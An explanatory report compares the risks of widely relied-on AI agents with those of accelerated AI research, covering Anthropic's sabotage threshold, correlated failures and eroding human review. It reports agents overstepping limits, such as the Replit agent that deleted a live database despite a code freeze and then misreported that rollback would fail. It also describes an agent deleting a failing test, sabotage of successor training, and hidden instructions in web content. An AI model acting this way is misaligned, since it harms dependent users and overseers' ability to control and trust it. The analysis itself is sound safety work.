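# Risks of widely relied-on autonomous AI systems, compared with the risks of accelerated AI research

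## What are widely relied-on autonomous AI systems, and why assess their risks separately?

Widely relied-on autonomous AI systems are AI agents whose work people and organisations accept without redoing it or checking all of it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a code editor or an email account, with little or no human action between the steps. Agents now write software, handle data and make decisions for many companies, including the companies that build AI.

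Widespread dependence on AI agents can cause harm in several ways. One mistake can affect everybody who uses the same agent. People can lose the habit of checking agents' work. An agent that pursues something its developer never intended can misuse access it already has, well before any AI system is strong enough to overpower human control. Faster AI research poses a different risk. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, new capabilities may arrive sooner than anyone can test or govern them. The dangers overlap because agents that do AI research inside a developer also have some of the most sensitive access there is. Until February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tied its safeguards against misbehaving agents to a test of how well AI could do AI research.

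### A coding agent that merges its own changes

Suppose a company that sells payroll software gives a coding agent a bug report. The agent searches the code, edits two files, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. It then *merges* the change, adding the new code to the main copy from which the company builds the software its customers run.

*Autonomy* is how much of that sequence runs without a human decision. It is low if an engineer approves every edit, and high if she only files the bug report and the agent does the rest, including putting the fix live. An *affordance* is something the agent's access lets it do, whether or not it ever does it. The permission that lets this agent merge a bug fix may also let it merge a change to the code that handles employees' bank details.

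*Reliance* is the degree to which the company lets the agent's work take effect without redoing or fully checking it. It can rise even if no settings change. Suppose the company requires an engineer to approve each merge. In the first month she reads every line, but by the sixth she only glances at the test results before approving. An auditor could list the agent's affordances in an afternoon, but would have to watch people work to measure reliance.

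Chat use is different, even when the underlying model is the same, because a person has to act on each answer before it has any effect. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a fix gets text back, and nothing happens to the payroll until she copies it in. She may copy it without checking, which is also a form of reliance.

### Why capability alone does not set the risk

A highly capable agent on an isolated machine can do less damage than a mediocre one that merges code into a payment system. Anthropic made a similar point with two illustrative cases in its company-wide *Risk Report* (February 2026). The cases concern *sabotage*, Anthropic's term for an AI system tampering with an organisation's systems, research or decisions in a way that raises the risk of later catastrophe. Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely where models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and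 people review and rework their output. It called the harm "highly plausible" where models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, much as senior staff do, though the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring.

Those cases change capability and oversight at the same time, so they cannot show how much each contributes. A better illustration comes from models that Anthropic trains to refuse requests less often, for use in safety tests. One of them scored modestly higher than its ordinary counterpart on measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage, though still within the very low range of recent models. Anthropic nonetheless judged that this model, like its other models, posed a risk similar to or lower than that of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic does not generally use the low-refusal models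 in its coding tool or give them comparable opportunities for sabotage.

A better-behaved model can pose a higher risk. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it released only to a small number of partners, as its best-aligned model so far but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which reports the model's test results, explains that the model was so reliable that Anthropic used it broadly, often with more ways to act and less frequent human contact than earlier models had. The *System Card* compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, whose clients may face more danger than a novice's because they hire the expert for harder climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this admission one of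 the most important sentences in the document.

The analogy shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is. If an agent fails a tenth as often as its predecessor but its owner gives it twenty times as many chances to do serious damage, the expected number of serious failures doubles. With five times as many chances, the expected number halves. Determining which case applies requires figures on agents' access and oversight as well as their behaviour.

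*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend. It does not require malice or a secret plan. If the payroll agent cannot make a failing test pass and deletes the test instead, it has pursued its assigned aim by unintended means. Misalignment may be *pervasive*, appearing in most situations a model encounters, or *context-dependent*, appearing only in some, such as when a task has become nearly impossible. Anthropic's account of sabotage covers models that pursue dangerous goals persistently or occasionally, as well as more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations. Including mistakes matters because an investigator who finds a disabled safety check may not be able to tell whether the model was pursuing a dangerous goal or made a mistake, and the damage can be the same.

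### How Anthropic came to separate the two dangers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. It pairs levels of AI capability or use with safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

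Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, added an entry called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". The entry covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". An agent capable of subterfuge could conceal what it is doing, for example by describing a harmful code change as a routine clean-up. For the entry to apply, these features together must make it plausible that the systems could, deliberately or inadvertently, commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

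The threshold probably would not cover the payroll agent, however much its owner relied on it, because wrecked payrolls do not make a global catastrophe more likely, but it could cover an agent that edits the training code of the next Claude model. Anthropic expected the entry to apply in the near term mostly to systems used heavily within major AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. It might later apply to government use as well. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also focused on deployment within Anthropic or a major government. The threshold therefore covers only a small, severe part of the harm that can result from depending on agents.

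Earlier versions of the policy had no such entry. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it split this into two levels. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI. Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had identified the most pressing risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels.

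The link made some sense. In a May 2025 changelog entry, reprinted in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic described the threat at AI R&D-4 as mainly sabotage from within by AI systems, and a model good enough to replace a researcher would presumably also receive a researcher's access. But a model can receive access before it is that skilled, and by early 2026 this had happened. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether better tooling could, more likely than not, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so, and they cited its trouble with ambiguous tasks that last a week. Anthropic was already using the model in its research, model training and security, in some settings with no human operator.

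Anthropic had begun to loosen the link before it rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4 as practice for a requirement that no model had yet triggered. It uses "sabotage" to distinguish misaligned behaviour whose dangers grow with capability from failings such as hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. An internal team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report. Both agreed with its conclusion about the level of risk but raised doubts about some of the argument and evidence.

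On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that it judged Opus 4.6 to be below AI R&D-4, but that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage report for the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy listed sabotage and automated research as separate entries. In April, Anthropic described the sabotage threshold as similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 but revised to fit the threat better, and said that several past models would meet it.

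The practical reason to assess the two risks separately is that a model can meet the threshold for one and not the other. In its February risk report, Anthropic said that some of its models met the reliance threshold, but that it considered Opus 4.6 far from able to automate research and development. It also concluded that Mythos Preview met the first threshold but not the second. Under the old arrangement, if Anthropic found that a model could not yet replace a junior researcher, it would not have had to argue that the model's existing access was safe.

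When Anthropic said in February that its models met the threshold, the wording it quoted mentioned reliance, access and autonomous operation but left out subterfuge. Read strictly, the statement confirmed only part of Anthropic's own definition. The April document removes most of the doubt, because in it Anthropic included subterfuge in the definition and applied it to Mythos Preview and some earlier models.

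By July, in version 3.4, the entry had been renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but its definition had not changed. The LessWrong forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists nearly the same name among the threat models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered that report's higher risk rating, for which Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

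| Date | Source | Name of the danger | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues | Sabotage risk | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, risk report | High-stakes sabotage opportunities | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | Early-stage misalignment risk | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
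| August 2026 | Axios, on the August risk report | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Anthropic assigned every rating in the table itself. Williams and Freund objected that the company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact, so it will "effectively be grading its own homework". The rules on external review support their objection for this danger in particular, because crossing the reliance threshold does not by itself trigger a review. Under version 3.4, external review becomes mandatory when a report covers a model past the *research-automation* threshold and also withholds important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at Anthropic, requests it.

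### How far reliance has gone

Counts of chatbot users, or of firms that have adopted AI, are weak evidence of reliance on agents because they don't record whether an agent acted, what it could access or whether anyone checked the result. A user may be counted just for opening a chat window, and a firm just for buying a licence.

The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models, and it comes from Anthropic itself. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that did structured reporting on the risks of models used internally. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was widely used in its research, model training, security and deployment safeguards. The company described the model as capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and as reliable only at a much smaller set of simpler tasks. Staff were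 therefore already relying on a model that Anthropic did not consider reliable across the range of work it did.

Even the share of a company's merged code that an agent writes would not show how much the company relies on the agent, because it measures only output. With the same share, a company's reliance could be modest if engineers read every line before merging, but the company would depend heavily on its agent if they read only a tenth of the code.

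Anthropic said it knew less about how outsiders used its models, but it believed that the general public, major governments and major technology companies, including some other frontier developers, would make substantial use of Opus 4.6. A variant of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was already in use in classified government settings.

Figures on how closely people check AI systems' work would measure reliance much better than figures on use, such as the share of merged code. Anthropic watches for some signs of this kind. The February report listed developments that would undercut its argument that the risk was very low. One was a critical safety or security research function in which models did nearly all the important work and no human expert routinely reviewed it closely enough to spot serious problems. Another was a model deployed in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical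 staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. A third was credible evidence that a major government using Claude let any language-model system heavily influence high-stakes decisions.

### Expected harm, marginal risk and absolute risk

*Expected harm* is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm if it happens. It lets us compare very different risks, such as a bug that delays a thousand firms by an hour each and a remote chance of disaster. But it leaves out whether anyone could undo the damage or would notice it in time. A *risk profile* includes both of these as well as likelihood and size, along with the cause, the pathways to harm, the warning signs and the state of the evidence.

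Sabotage does its worst harm indirectly, by making some later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's benchmark for a very large effect was a relative increase of at least 50 percent in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. If the catastrophe has probability *P* without sabotage and would do harm *H*, its expected harm is *P* × *H*. Sabotage that raises the probability by half adds 0.5 × *P* × *H*, which is why Anthropic put the harm of sabotage at about half that of the catastrophe itself. That figure assumes the sabotage succeeds. If it succeeds with probability *q*, the expected harm is *q* × 0.5 × *P* × *H*. With invented values of 1 percent for *q* and 2 percent for *P*, the result is one ten-thousandth of *H*. Whether that is tolerable depends on *H*, and no experiment has measured *q* or *P*. Anthropic had in mind the same catastrophes it described under automated research, so its estimate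 of how bad sabotage could be depends on its view of the risks of automated research.

A developer's *marginal risk* is the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. *Absolute risk*, in Anthropic's usage, is the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten developers' agents each carry an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 percent. If one developer withdraws, that chance falls to about 8.6 percent. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore less than one percentage point, even though the absolute risk is close to 10 percent.

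Anthropic's policy has moved between these standards. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. In version 3.0, it argued that if one developer paused alone, competitors with the weakest protections might set the pace, and it turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund accepted that this collective-action problem is real, but thought that dropping the implied promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Some checks remain. If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and a marginal argument plays a major role in its decision to proceed, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

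Marginal reasoning fits some dangers better than others. If one chatbot refuses to help a criminal, the criminal may turn to another, so a single developer's caution may change little. But if Anthropic withdraws an agent's write access to its training code, no competitor's agent will tamper with that code instead. A marginal argument would then have to claim that the work, and the risk, would move to a less careful company.

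## What harm can errors do when many users depend on the same agents?

An agent with no unintended aims still makes mistakes, and the number depends on how much work it does. If an agent makes a serious error once in a million tasks and its users give it ten million tasks a day, they should expect 10 serious errors a day, or about 3,650 a year. A bookkeeper with the same error rate who did fifty tasks a day for forty years would complete about half a million tasks, and would more likely than not retire without making a serious error.

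Ten errors a day can still be an improvement. If people doing the same work made a serious error once in 100,000 tasks, they would make a hundred a day. Users can estimate from the raw count how much cleaning up to expect, but they can't judge from it whether they were wrong to switch to the agents, which depends partly on how bad the errors are.

Average losses are a poor guide to the harm that agents' errors can do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 review, describes "heavy-tailed" severity as common among agents, meaning that most failures are benign but some are catastrophic. If 999 of every thousand failures cost $10 each and the remaining one costs $1 million, the average is about $1,010 per failure. But a company that has had only a hundred failures has a 90 percent chance of having seen none of the expensive ones, in which case it would calculate an average of $10.

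### Errors that take effect before anyone looks

A person who asks a chatbot for help can catch a mistake before acting on the answer. But if the payroll agent misreads a tax rule and can deploy its own change, employees receive the wrong pay before the engineer learns of the error from their complaints. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

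Agents also build on their own earlier steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself will complete a fifty-step task without error in only about 60 percent of attempts. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so they can do better, but an early error they miss can affect everything they do afterwards.

The harm then depends on whether anyone can undo the result. An engineer can reverse a bad edit to a file in seconds if the old version still exists, but she can't unsend an email. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which Nagaraj and Lee (2026) wrote in a personal capacity while working within the US Federal Reserve system, adapts a formula from bank lending to cases like these. A bank estimates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the proportion it would lose and the amount outstanding. For an agent,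 Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its *blast radius*, or how far the harm extends.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detection and rollback cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A system that makes a person confirm every deletion would not satisfy this assumption.

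### Accidents during ordinary work

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, which is meant to prevent changes to live systems, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent was working on a project Lemkin had given it, with access that Replit's platform allowed, but it had no permission to delete the data.

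A second error could have made the loss permanent. The agent's reply to Lemkin was that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to NDTV, he also said that users could restore Replit's backups with one click, and promised a refund and a post-mortem.

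The agent's output included an explanation that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence about the cause. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning when asked, but that the account has no necessary connection with the truth.

The facts of an accident at Amazon in December 2025 are in dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its Kiro coding agent make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS normally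 requires.

Amazon instead blamed user error: a misconfigured role that controlled what the user could access. It said the incident briefly interrupted one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon nevertheless responded to the December incident by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

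The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than they seem to. Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved, but called this a coincidence and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool. This kind of damage requires both an overly broad permission and a decision, by a person or an agent, to use it destructively. The risk therefore depends on how often an agent with that permission makes a destructive choice, compared with an engineer in the same position. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement gives no error rates with or without them.

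In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost both its live database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that, according to founder Jeremy Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them with a single command, causing a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. His cloud provider, Railway, let one command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on that same volume. The agent also had an access key that worked well beyond the test environment.

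In all three cases, a control outside the model could have prevented or limited the damage, such as a separate database, a second approval or a backup stored elsewhere. None of the reports gives the number of similar tasks that agents completed safely, so we can't use them to estimate how often such accidents happen.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, usually measure success rates from a single attempt at each task. Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempt each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other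 24.

Agents with the same average success rate can perform very differently over repeated attempts. Suppose agents A and B each succeed in 80 percent of attempts. Agent A always succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has an 80 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task. A benchmark with one attempt per task would give them about the same score. Over five attempts per task, agent B would succeed at least once on 99.97 percent of tasks (1 − 0.2⁵) but every time on only 33 percent (0.8⁵). For agent A, both figures would be 80 percent.

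Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of consistency by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The average over tasks was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. The overall reliability score also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, that score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, even though the models had become much more accurate.

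Newer models did, however, estimate their own confidence more realistically and break fewer of the rules that the researchers checked. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail on purpose, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models may have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more from run to run.

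Two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, and the researchers used only one software set-up for each. A language model judged the rule violations, which adds its own errors. The tests are also too small to find rare disasters. Five runs of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 attempts. If an agent did something catastrophic once in a thousand attempts, there would be a 44 percent chance that none of the 825 showed it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent attempts without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite an even lower rate, the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

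High consistency can be a risk when many users depend on the same agent. Agent A would get a perfect consistency score despite failing the same fifth of its tasks every time. That may be acceptable for a single company, which can learn which tasks not to give the agent. But if ten thousand companies give it one of those tasks on the same morning, it will fail for all of them at once.

### What correlation does to the number of failures

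Suppose 10,000 companies each run one agent, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, ten agents fail each day. How much that number varies from day to day depends on *r*, the correlation between any two agents' failures. *r* is 0 if one agent's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail, and 1 if the two always fail on the same days.

For *n* agents that each fail with probability *p*, and with the same correlation *r* between every pair, the variance of the number of failures is

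*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The first part, *np*(1 − *p*), is the variance if the agents fail independently. The term (*n* − 1)*r* appears because each agent can fail together with any of the *n* − 1 others. With 10,000 agents, there are so many pairs that even a weak correlation matters. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives a typical distance from the average.

| Correlation *r* | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
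|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

If every failure does the same amount of harm, correlation does not change the expected total harm. Correlation matters when a hundred failures on one day do more harm than ten failures on each of ten days. For example, a support team that can repair fifty agents a day would almost never fall behind if failures were independent, but could have a backlog after a single bad day if they were correlated.

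Even *r* doesn't show how many agents could fail at once. In this example, the correlation would be 0.01 if about 110 agents failed on one day in eleven and none failed on the other ten. It would also be 0.01 if about ten agents failed on nearly every day and all 10,000 failed together once in 100,000 days, or about once in 270 years. The average and standard deviation are the same in both cases, but the support team could clear the first backlog in a few days, while the second would take at least 200 days. In the second case, a company with a few years of records would probably see nothing unusual before all the agents failed together.

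Adding more agents does not remove the problem. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the *share* of agents that fail drops from 0.03 percent with 10,000 agents to 0.003 percent with a million. With *r* at 0.01, it stays at about 0.32 percent in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee prove a related result for agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that many products use: the average loss in the worst cases never falls below a certain floor, however many agents there are. They conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. Their paper is preliminary, and they describe its numerical parameters as illustrative. They leave fitting their mathematical model to real data as the central open problem, so the paper shows how such a floor could arise but not how high it is.

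### Where correlation comes from

The most obvious source of errors shared by many users is a shared model. This is a form of *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as farmers might all plant the same crop. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that monoculture can make decisions worse overall, even without a sudden breakdown and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each user alone. If every firm screens applicants with the same algorithm, the firms lose the benefit of a second opinion.

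Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

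Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More surprisingly, so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. If this pattern holds for agents, more accurate models could make fewer errors but have a larger fraction of them in common.

The 60 percent figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once, so it isn't the *r* in the formula. The comparison with random choice also exaggerates the agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would tend to pick them too. And answering multiple-choice questions is very different from what an agent does when it edits payroll code.

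In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of this gap may reflect agreement about who was unqualified, since 20 careful recruiters would also turn down many of the same people. The experiment is still closer to real use than a quiz, because the models ranked real résumés against real job descriptions.

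Shared errors also weaken automated checking. Suppose an agent introduces a bug in one change out of 1,000, and a second model reviews the changes. If the two models' errors are unrelated and the reviewer misses one bug in ten, one change in 10,000 reaches users with a bug. But if the reviewer tends to miss the same bugs that the agent does, and so misses nine in ten, nine changes in 10,000 reach users with a bug, compared with ten if there were no review. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself, and so overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models from the same company.

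Taking a vote among several models does not reliably correct errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, a benchmark from October 2026, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The vote did worse partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones, so shared errors do not explain the whole gap.

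A faulty update can make many systems fail on the same day. On 19 July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of them by hand. An AI supplier can likewise change the model behind thousands of agents at once, and the resulting errors may be harder to spot than a crash. An agent that has become slightly worse at tax calculations may run for weeks before anyone notices.

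Supplier outages are easier to notice but can also be hard to avoid. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which major cloud providers offer ready-made AI capabilities that other organisations build into their own products. A company that buys two products from two vendors may therefore depend on the same supplier for both. A supplier that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Two such suppliers, if independent, would both be down at the same time for only about half a minute a year. But if half of each one's downtime came from a cloud service they shared, both would be down together for more than four hours. An outage in the middle of a task can also do damage. If an agent deletes an environment and loses its connection before recreating it, the user is worse off than if the agent had never started.

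Finally, agents can fail together because they read the same content. An attacker who hides instructions in a popular web page or software package may mislead every agent that opens it. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns $20 for each agent it compromises. It is profitable only if it compromises more than 2,500 agents, so a widely used model is a more attractive target. Nagaraj and Lee argue more generally that the shared risk grows with the number of agents if the attacker's prize grows in proportion to that number but the cost does not.

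The shared text can cause harm without being malicious. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026, one lasting six hours. She cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

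According to Amazon, the agent only gave advice and a person acted on it. The company also said the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. But the outdated page could have misled any engineer who asked the tool a similar question.

### How much evidence there is, and what sharing gains

Agents may also cause harm by reacting to each other, even without a shared fault. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a smart electricity grid in which trading agents copy one another and make prices swing. They identified this risk from the literature and from scenarios they constructed, not from an actual grid failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, even if each agent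 has passed a safety evaluation.

None of the accidents described above is a clear case of many agents failing together. Those at Replit and PocketOS each hit one customer, and the December outage affected one service in one region, according to Amazon. Correlated failures may be rare, agents may not yet have been used widely enough for long enough for one to appear, or nobody may be in a position to see them. Estimating *r* requires comparing failures across many companies over the same period, which a company cannot do by looking only at its own agents. A supplier can see many of its customers' problems, but it has little commercial reason to publish them.

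There are good reasons to share an agent despite these risks. Suppose 10,000 companies can either use many different agents that each fail independently once in 1,000 days, or share a better one that fails each company once in 2,000 days, with a correlation of 0.01 between companies' failures. Sharing would cut the average from ten failures a day to five but raise the standard deviation from about 3 to about 22. A company that can absorb its own failures might reasonably prefer the shared agent, while a regulator worried about all the companies failing at once might not.

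Even in hiring, the standard example of monoculture, the effects can be good as well as bad. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. If firms agree about whom they want, the applicants who receive offers have more to choose from, and the firms still hire a similar number of people.

When many users share an agent, one fix can also reach all of them. After Lemkin lost his database, Replit responded by rolling out separate development and live databases on its platform, so other customers could benefit too. If each customer had built its own agent, each might have had to learn from its own accident.

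A supplier sends out fixes and faults by the same route. It can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing each change to 1 percent of users first. With 10,000 agents, a bad update would reach 100 of them before the supplier could stop it, while a good one would reach everybody a little later. This works well for faults that show up quickly, but it can miss those that appear later. If a payroll agent's new version miscalculated only the year-end tax forms, a trial in March would not reveal the error, and every customer would have the faulty version by December.

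## How does dependence weaken people's ability to check and replace agents?

If a company's payroll agent has a fault that affects the year-end tax forms, the damage depends partly on whether people can find and correct it. An engineer who reads the agent's changes may find the fault in March. Someone who knows the tax rules can correct the forms by hand in December, provided the company can run its payroll without the agent in the meantime. Dependence can weaken each of these safeguards. People check an agent less as it proves reliable, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Their employer may also reorganise its work around the agent until switching it off becomes too expensive or disruptive.

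### Why people check less

Most reviews of a reliable agent's work find nothing wrong. Suppose reviewing a change takes ten minutes and always catches a bug if there is one. If one change in 100 contains a bug, an engineer spends about 17 hours reviewing for each bug she finds. If the agent improves to one in 1,000, she spends about 167 hours, and her employer may reasonably want her to spend that time on other work.

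*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, can lead people to check less than this calculation justifies. The calculation can also mislead because it relies on the agent's past error rate, which a new version of the model may suddenly change, and on the harm done by a typical bug, which is a poor guide to the harm the worst one could do.

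When people check an agent less because it has improved, they can lose most of the benefit of the improvement. Suppose an agent introduces bugs in 1,000 of every million changes, and engineers read every change and catch 80 percent of the bugs. The other 200 reach customers. The agent then becomes five times as reliable, so the engineers read only a fifth of its changes. They catch 32 of the 200 bugs, and 168 still reach customers. A misaligned agent that can predict which changes the engineers will skip could put a harmful change among them, and the engineers would have no chance of catching it.

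Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 did it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

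Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But the study has no count of the mistakes either group missed, so it doesn't show that watching catches as many as approving did. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, in which case their habits changed less than the comparison suggests.

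Fewer interventions can mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It classified about 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 percent, as irreversible.

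Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. This is a fair point if people approve actions without reading them. Anthropic would instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. That is a better question, but a regulator would find the answer much harder to verify than a log of approvals.

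### Code review when output doubles

People may also check less because they can't keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

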